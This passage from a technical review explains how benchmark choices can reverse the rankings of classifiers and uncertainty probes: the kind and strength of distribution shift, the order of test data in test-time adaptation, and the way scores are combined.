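In the two-feature example, the offset alone can determine which classifier performs better. Designers of real benchmarks choose the kind and strength of the shift, the order of the test data and how to combine the scores. Researchers have found that each of these choices can reverse a ranking, although some rankings change little.

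### New inputs and changed correlations

A test set can contain features that never appeared in training, such as pencil lines when all the training images were photographs. It can also contain familiar features that now go with different labels, as when the colors of digits swap. Ye, Li and colleagues (2022), in *OoD-Bench*, call the appearance of new features diversity shift, and a change in the link between familiar features and labels correlation shift. Let p and q be the training and test distributions of the features z that do not determine the label. Then

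diversity shift = ½ ∫ₛ |p(z) − q(z)| dz,

correlation shift = ½ ∫ₜ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ |p(y ∣ z) − q(y ∣ z)| dz.

The diversity integral covers feature values that occur in only one of the two distributions, and the correlation integral covers values that occur in both. The sum runs over the labels y. Both measures lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose half the digits are red and half are green. In the training set, 10% of red digits and 90% of green digits belong to class 1, and in the test set these percentages are swapped. The correlation shift is then 0.8 and the diversity shift is 0. If every test digit is blue instead, the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is 0.

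Nobody has a list of the relevant features for real images, so Ye and colleagues train a network to distinguish training examples from test examples, then estimate the distributions of the features it has learned. On colored digits with a reversal of this size, they estimated the correlation shift at 0.67.

They compared ordinary training with 15 specialised methods on four data sets dominated by diversity shift and three dominated by correlation shift. On each data set, a method scored +1 if it beat ordinary training by more than the standard error, −1 if it lost by more than that, and 0 otherwise. The table gives total scores and mean accuracies for five of the methods.

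| Method | Score, diversity shift | Accuracy | Score, correlation shift | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | 71.1% | −1 | 61.4% |
| MMD | +2 | 69.7% | −1 | 68.5% |
| SagNet | +1 | 70.4% | −2 | 62.0% |
| Ordinary training | 0 | 70.5% | 0 | 63.1% |
| VREx | −1 | 70.0% | +1 | 71.7% |
| GroupDRO | −1 | 68.9% | +1 | 63.7% |

No method scored above ordinary training on both kinds of shift. VREx penalises differences in error between training domains, and GroupDRO concentrates on the domain with the highest error. Both scored better than ordinary training under correlation shift and worse under diversity shift. RSC, which suppresses the features a network relies on most, scored better than ordinary training under diversity shift and worse under correlation shift.

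Whether MMD, which makes the features of different training domains more alike, beats ordinary training depends on how the results are combined across data sets. By a score that counts wins and losses on each data set, MMD does better than ordinary training under diversity shift and worse under correlation shift. Mean accuracy reverses both results. Under correlation shift, MMD gained more than 20 percentage points on colored digits but lost one to three points on each of the other two data sets, so its average was higher even though it did worse on two of the three.

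The kind of shift also predicts a method's ranking only roughly. VREx and GroupDRO have positive scores only because of their results on colored digits, and RSC had the highest accuracy of all the methods on one of the correlation data sets. Tuning may also have affected the rankings, because Ye and colleagues used data from the test domain to choose settings for colored digits and for a set of celebrity photographs, but not for most of the diversity data sets.

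### Corruption tests and training data

ImageNet-C, for years the standard test of robustness to image corruption, applies 15 corruptions such as noise, blur and fog to ImageNet photographs at five strengths. Developers often prepare models for such tests by randomly altering the training images, a method called data augmentation. They leave out the corruptions used in the test to keep it fair.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this precaution may not be enough. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different augmentations and tested them on images with motion blur. Geometric augmentations, such as shifting the image, helped considerably, while color changes did not. None of the augmentations included blur, but overlaying several shifted copies of an image produces something much like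 a blurred image.

To test this more widely, Mintun and colleagues combined nine basic alterations in every possible way, giving 512 augmentation schemes. They drew 100,000 random alterations from each scheme and used a trained network's internal features to measure the distance from each test corruption to the nearest alteration. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error rate. They used the nearest alteration because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost no training images contained it.

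They then chose new corruptions that were as unlike the original 15 as possible. Augmentation methods designed for robustness did much worse on these, though some still beat a network trained without such methods. Part of their advantage on the standard test therefore came from augmentations that resembled its corruptions, and the rest was more general.

Models trained on web images may have already seen the kinds of corruption used to test them. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found web images with the same kinds of noise, blur and compression as ImageNet-C. They designed six artificial distortions that are rare on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures. Across 58 models, accuracy plateaued on ImageNet-C but varied widely on the new distortions. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants.

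A test that separates models clearly is useful, but the wide spread in accuracy is partly a result of the design. Li and colleagues chose distortions that were difficult for current models, and adjusted the strengths of the distortions so that accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to chance. A model that does well on mosaics and stickers may still fail under another unfamiliar change.

Pretraining also complicates comparisons of training methods. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) divided the DomainBed test images by how well CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, already matched each one to its correct label. Recent methods that start from CLIP were very accurate on the well-matched images, sometimes more so than a model trained on the test domain itself. All the methods performed badly on the poorly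 matched images, where the recent method CLIPood did slightly worse than a combination of two older ones. Apparent progress on DomainBed therefore depends on the test's mix of well-matched and poorly matched images.

### Strength

*CNS-Bench* compares more than 40 classifiers on pictures that an image generator changes gradually. It covers eight changes of style and six of weather, at strengths from 0 to 2.5. For cartoon style, the main architectures keep the same order at every strength. For painting style, a standard vision transformer (ViT) loses less accuracy than the others when the change is slight but more when it is strong. Rankings also change with strength for reduced contrast, one of the ImageNet-C corruptions.

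Averaging over all 14 changes gives the following accuracies for five of the classifiers:

| Classifier | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 79% |
| DeiT3-B | 91% | 90% | 88% | 84% | 79% |
| ResNet-152 | 89% | 88% | 85% | 80% | 73% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet | 87% | 86% | 82% | 77% | 69% |
| ViT-B/16, trained as part of CLIP | 87% | 88% | 87% | 86% | 81% |

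The models in the first four rows keep the same ranking until ConvNeXt and DeiT3 tie at the greatest strength. CLIP is only as accurate as the worst classifier at the lowest strength, but more accurate than all of them at the greatest. The two ViT models have the same basic architecture and the same accuracy on unchanged images, but their accuracy differs by 12 percentage points at a strength of 2.5.

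The test may favor CLIP, however. Strong changes sometimes make an object unrecognisable, so four automatic checks filter out such images, and three of the checks rely on CLIP. Images that CLIP can't match to the right class are therefore more likely to be removed.

The benchmark also records failure points. For an image X of class c, let X(s) be the version changed with strength s. The failure point of a classifier f is

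min {s : f(X(s)) ≠ c},

the lowest strength at which it gives the wrong label. In the two-feature example, each unit of offset raises classifier A's output by 0.857. An input from class 2 with an output of −0.857 therefore reaches the threshold, its failure point, at an offset of 1. For classifier C, which ignores the unstable feature, an input that is right at the start never fails.

The distribution of failure points over many images shows whether a classifier degrades gradually or suddenly. Under snow, failures increase steadily as the shift gets stronger. Under cartoon style, most failures occur near a strength of 1.5, perhaps because classifiers start to predict the ImageNet class "comic book". Under painting style, DeiT3's failures increase gradually, while ConvNeXt's rise sharply at 1.5. A developer who expects only slight changes could accept a sudden rise in failures at 1.5, but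 would need to know the strength at which it occurs.

Even with the same images and shift strengths, the ranking can depend on whether one counts errors or the increase in errors. ConvNeXt-B makes fewer errors overall than DeiT3-B, with a corruption error of 0.359 against 0.396, measured relative to an old reference network. But DeiT3-B starts from a lower accuracy and loses less of it, so it scores better on the relative measure, which subtracts the errors made on unchanged images. There it scores 0.610 against 0.686 for ConvNeXt-B, where lower is better. Correcting instead for the usual linear relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy put ConvNeXt ahead again.

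### The order of the test data

The order of the test examples is part of the test shift in test-time adaptation, where a model keeps adjusting itself to the unlabeled inputs it receives. The model's accuracy on an example depends on the examples that came before it, whereas a fixed classifier has the same accuracy on a test set in any order.

In the two-feature example, continually resetting the threshold to the average of recent outputs cancels an offset only if the classes arrive well mixed. During a long run of inputs from class 1, the threshold moves to the mean of class 1, and A, B and C all drop to 50% accuracy, even without an offset. With a fixed threshold, A would stay at 87.8%.

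*On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports similar failures in image classifiers. The table gives error rates on corrupted CIFAR-10 images in an ordinary stream and in a time-correlated one, where images of the same class tend to arrive together.

| Method | Ordinary stream | Time-correlated stream |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 44.3% | 44.3% |
| Tent | 21.7% | 79.6% |
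| SHOT | 21.0% | 51.2% |
| TTT | 20.0% | 29.7% |
| NOTE | 24.0% | 25.7% |
| MEMO, restarted for each batch | 38.1% | 12.7% |

Tent adjusts a network to make its predictions more confident, and rescales the network's internal signals using their mean and variance over each batch of test images. If a batch contains mostly one class, rescaling removes much of the information that identifies that class. Such batches hardly affect NOTE, which was designed for time-correlated data.

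MEMO's improvement is harder to explain. It restarts from the original model for each batch, so it carries nothing over from earlier images and should not benefit from their order. Zhao and colleagues credit its focus on individual images, but they also used each batch's true labels to choose the number of adjustment steps. When nearly all the images in a batch share a label, this choice can favor a model that predicts that label for every image. This explanation fits the results of a related test on uncorrupted images, with classes arriving in a very uneven mix, where MEMO's error was 0.1%, compared with 7.8% without adaptation.

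The order of the corruptions also matters. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) presented the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions one after another, in ten different orders. The unadapted network was 18.0% accurate in every order. The adaptation method SLR averaged 12.4%, with a reported variation of 7.7 percentage points between runs.

Press and colleagues suspected that such streams were too short to reveal slower failures, so they built Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each run has 7.5 million images, ten times as many as the older stream. Every image has two corruptions, and from image to image one gradually fades as the other grows. They measured the difficulty of each combination in advance and chose a path along which an unadapted network's accuracy stays roughly constant, so a fall in accuracy points to the adaptation method rather than to harder images. They used three levels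 of difficulty, three speeds of change and three orders of corruptions, for a total of 27 runs.

| Method | Older stream | CCC, medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 7.7% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 35.4% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 38.9% |

ETA is EATA without the penalty that keeps the network's weights close to their original values. On the older stream, the penalty seems to lower accuracy by two percentage points, so someone who had tested only on that stream would have removed it. On the longer stream, however, it prevents a collapse.

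RDumb, the researchers' own baseline, adapts much like ETA but returns to the original network after every 1,000 batches, or 64,000 images, so mistakes can't build up for longer than that. With a standard network, it ranked first on both streams in the table and on three others, so its lead did not depend on which of the five tests was used. In a further comparison across nine networks, it beat EATA on seven and trailed by at most 0.4 points on the other two.

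Whether adaptation helps can also depend on how much time the test allows and how it presents the corruptions. In *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints* (2023), methods that are too slow to adapt to every batch have to skip some. Skipping batches made some methods less accurate when they were reset for each corruption, but more accurate when they adapted to all the corruptions in sequence, because they had less chance to overfit to the early ones. *SloMo-Fast* (2025) includes streams that present the same corruptions from hardest to easiest and from easiest to hardest, which separates the effect of order from that of content.

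Recent tests routinely use long streams. *RDumb++* (2026) uses streams of a million images and warns that methods that look stable over 10,000 steps often fail badly by the end. One stream in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) repeats the same four corruptions 20 times, because repetition can also cause collapse. That paper uses streams chosen to provoke collapse, so its results show how a method can fail but not how often it would fail in use.

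### Uncertainty probes in language models

An uncertainty probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and predicts how reliable the model's answer is. Papers disagree about how well such probes work on new kinds of data. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed earlier evaluations and found that no two used the same combination of shifted data sets, 54% of the papers tested only one type of shift, and 46% left out a strong baseline that needs no training.

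Stacey and colleagues trained more than 2,000 probes on two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They kept the test sets fixed and made the shift stronger by changing the training data, always with the same number of examples. To score a probe, they discarded answers in order of estimated uncertainty and tracked the average correctness of the rest. The area under this curve, AUC, gives the prediction–rejection ratio:

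(AUC of probe − AUC of random order) / (AUC of perfect order − AUC of random order).

A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The table shows results for Llama on questions with short answers. The column headings describe the training data, and the researchers consider the shift stronger in columns further to the right.

| Method | Same data set | Many others, both tasks | One other, same task | Several, different task | One, different task |
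|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| SAPLMA, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Uhead, one layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Answer probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

HUQ-SATMD is the best method in the second column but worse than random in the third. A paper that reported only the second column could reasonably call it robust. SAPLMA and Uhead tie on familiar data but differ greatly in the second column. The choice of layer for SAPLMA matters much more under most of the shifts than without a shift.

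Answer probability is the probability that the language model assigned to its own answer. It needs no training data, so its score can't change across the table. It beat every probe in all four shifted settings for Gemma, and in all but one for Llama, where HUQ-SATMD won. This result is fairly stable for short answers, but for long answers, answer probability did no better than chance.

The columns don't form a simple scale of difficulty. SAPLMA's middle-layer probe did better after training on several data sets from a different task than on one data set from the same task, perhaps because the training data was more varied. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their degrees of shift mix several factors, including variety, answer length and task difficulty.

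Rankings also changed with the language model. In the last column's setting, SAPLMA's middle-layer probe beat SATRMD-MSP by 0.32 to 0.21 on Llama but lost by 0.21 to 0.52 on Gemma. For long answers, scores also depended on how correctness was judged. In the second column's setting, the same SAPLMA probe scored 0.03 on Llama when correctness was judged with an automatic measure of factual consistency, and 0.14 when it was judged with another language model.

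### Composite scores

Reporting every result separately makes models hard to compare, so some benchmarks combine the results into a single score. *ControlledShifts*, which divides the same driving recordings in different ways, combines them into two. Its three benchmarks hold out:

- scenes with many irrelevant road users, whom the test then removes
- scenes in which other road users pose more danger
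- scenes with unusual road layouts.

The models predict where vehicles will go. Five error measures cover the distance from the true path, missed predictions and collisions. For each measure, the score compares the model's error with that of a reference:

ratio = reference's error / model's error.

A ratio above 1 means the model did better than the reference. The score is the geometric mean of the ratios on familiar and held-out scenes, averaged over the five measures.

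The meaning of the score depends on the reference. Quality compares the model with a naive one that sees only the vehicle's own past movements, without a map or other traffic. Stability compares it with the same model trained and tested on a random split of the recordings. Suppose the naive model's error is 10 metres. A model whose error rises from 2 metres on the random split to 3 metres under the shift has a quality of 3.3 and a stability of 0.67. A model whose error is 8 metres both on the random split and under the shift has a quality of only 1.25 but a stability of 1.

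Each cell in the next table gives quality first and stability second.

| Model | Irrelevant road users | Danger | Road layout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 3.10 / 0.92 | 3.26 / 1.03 | 2.02 / 0.89 | 2.80 / 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.46 / 0.82 | 2.29 / 0.79 | 2.10 / 0.92 | 2.28 / 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.51 / 0.99 | 2.36 / 0.97 | 1.84 / 1.01 | 2.24 / 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.85 / 0.92 | 1.98 / 1.02 | 1.46 / 0.98 | 1.76 / 0.97 |
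| Naive model | 1.00 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.19 | 1.00 / 1.03 |

The naive model, which ignores the road and all other traffic, has the lowest average quality but the highest average stability, so someone choosing a model for stability alone would pick it. Among the other four models, the two with the highest quality have the lowest stability.

The rankings also change between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. Wayformer has the highest average quality, but AutoBot leads on road layout. Wayformer is the most stable model on the danger benchmark and the least stable on road layout. SceneTransformer, however, has the lowest quality of the four main models on every benchmark.

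Stability also reflects things other than robustness. The naive model scores 1.19 on road layout largely because those scenes are easier for it. Its typical error in the final position is about 8 metres there, compared with more than 10 metres on the random split. Wayformer scores 1.03 on the danger benchmark even though its final-position error is 11% higher on held-out scenes than on familiar ones. The geometric mean stays above 1 because Wayformer does so well on the familiar scenes.

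The ranking also depends on which error measures are averaged. AutoBot's lead on road layout comes from its low collision rate of about 2%, compared with about 5% for Wayformer. Without the collision measure, Wayformer would lead by 2.30 to 1.94. On collisions alone, Wayformer is slightly worse than the naive model. The researchers trained each model only once per benchmark, so chance differences between runs could also account for a gap as small as 2.10 to 2.02.

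Average accuracy can mislead even within a single benchmark. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) examined 19 multiple-choice benchmarks with 36 language models. They grouped questions that a model treats alike and calculated a score called harmony, which is high when many groups have accuracies near the overall average. They then removed very similar questions, removing more from benchmarks with low harmony. Accuracy changed substantially on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions, but stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

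Harmony can't replace the separate accuracies, because it measures the differences between them relative to their typical spread. Four equally large groups with accuracies of 70%, 75%, 80% and 85% have the same harmony as four with accuracies of 40%, 55%, 70% and 85%. A user whose questions come mostly from the weakest group would get about 70% accuracy in the first case and about 40% in the second.
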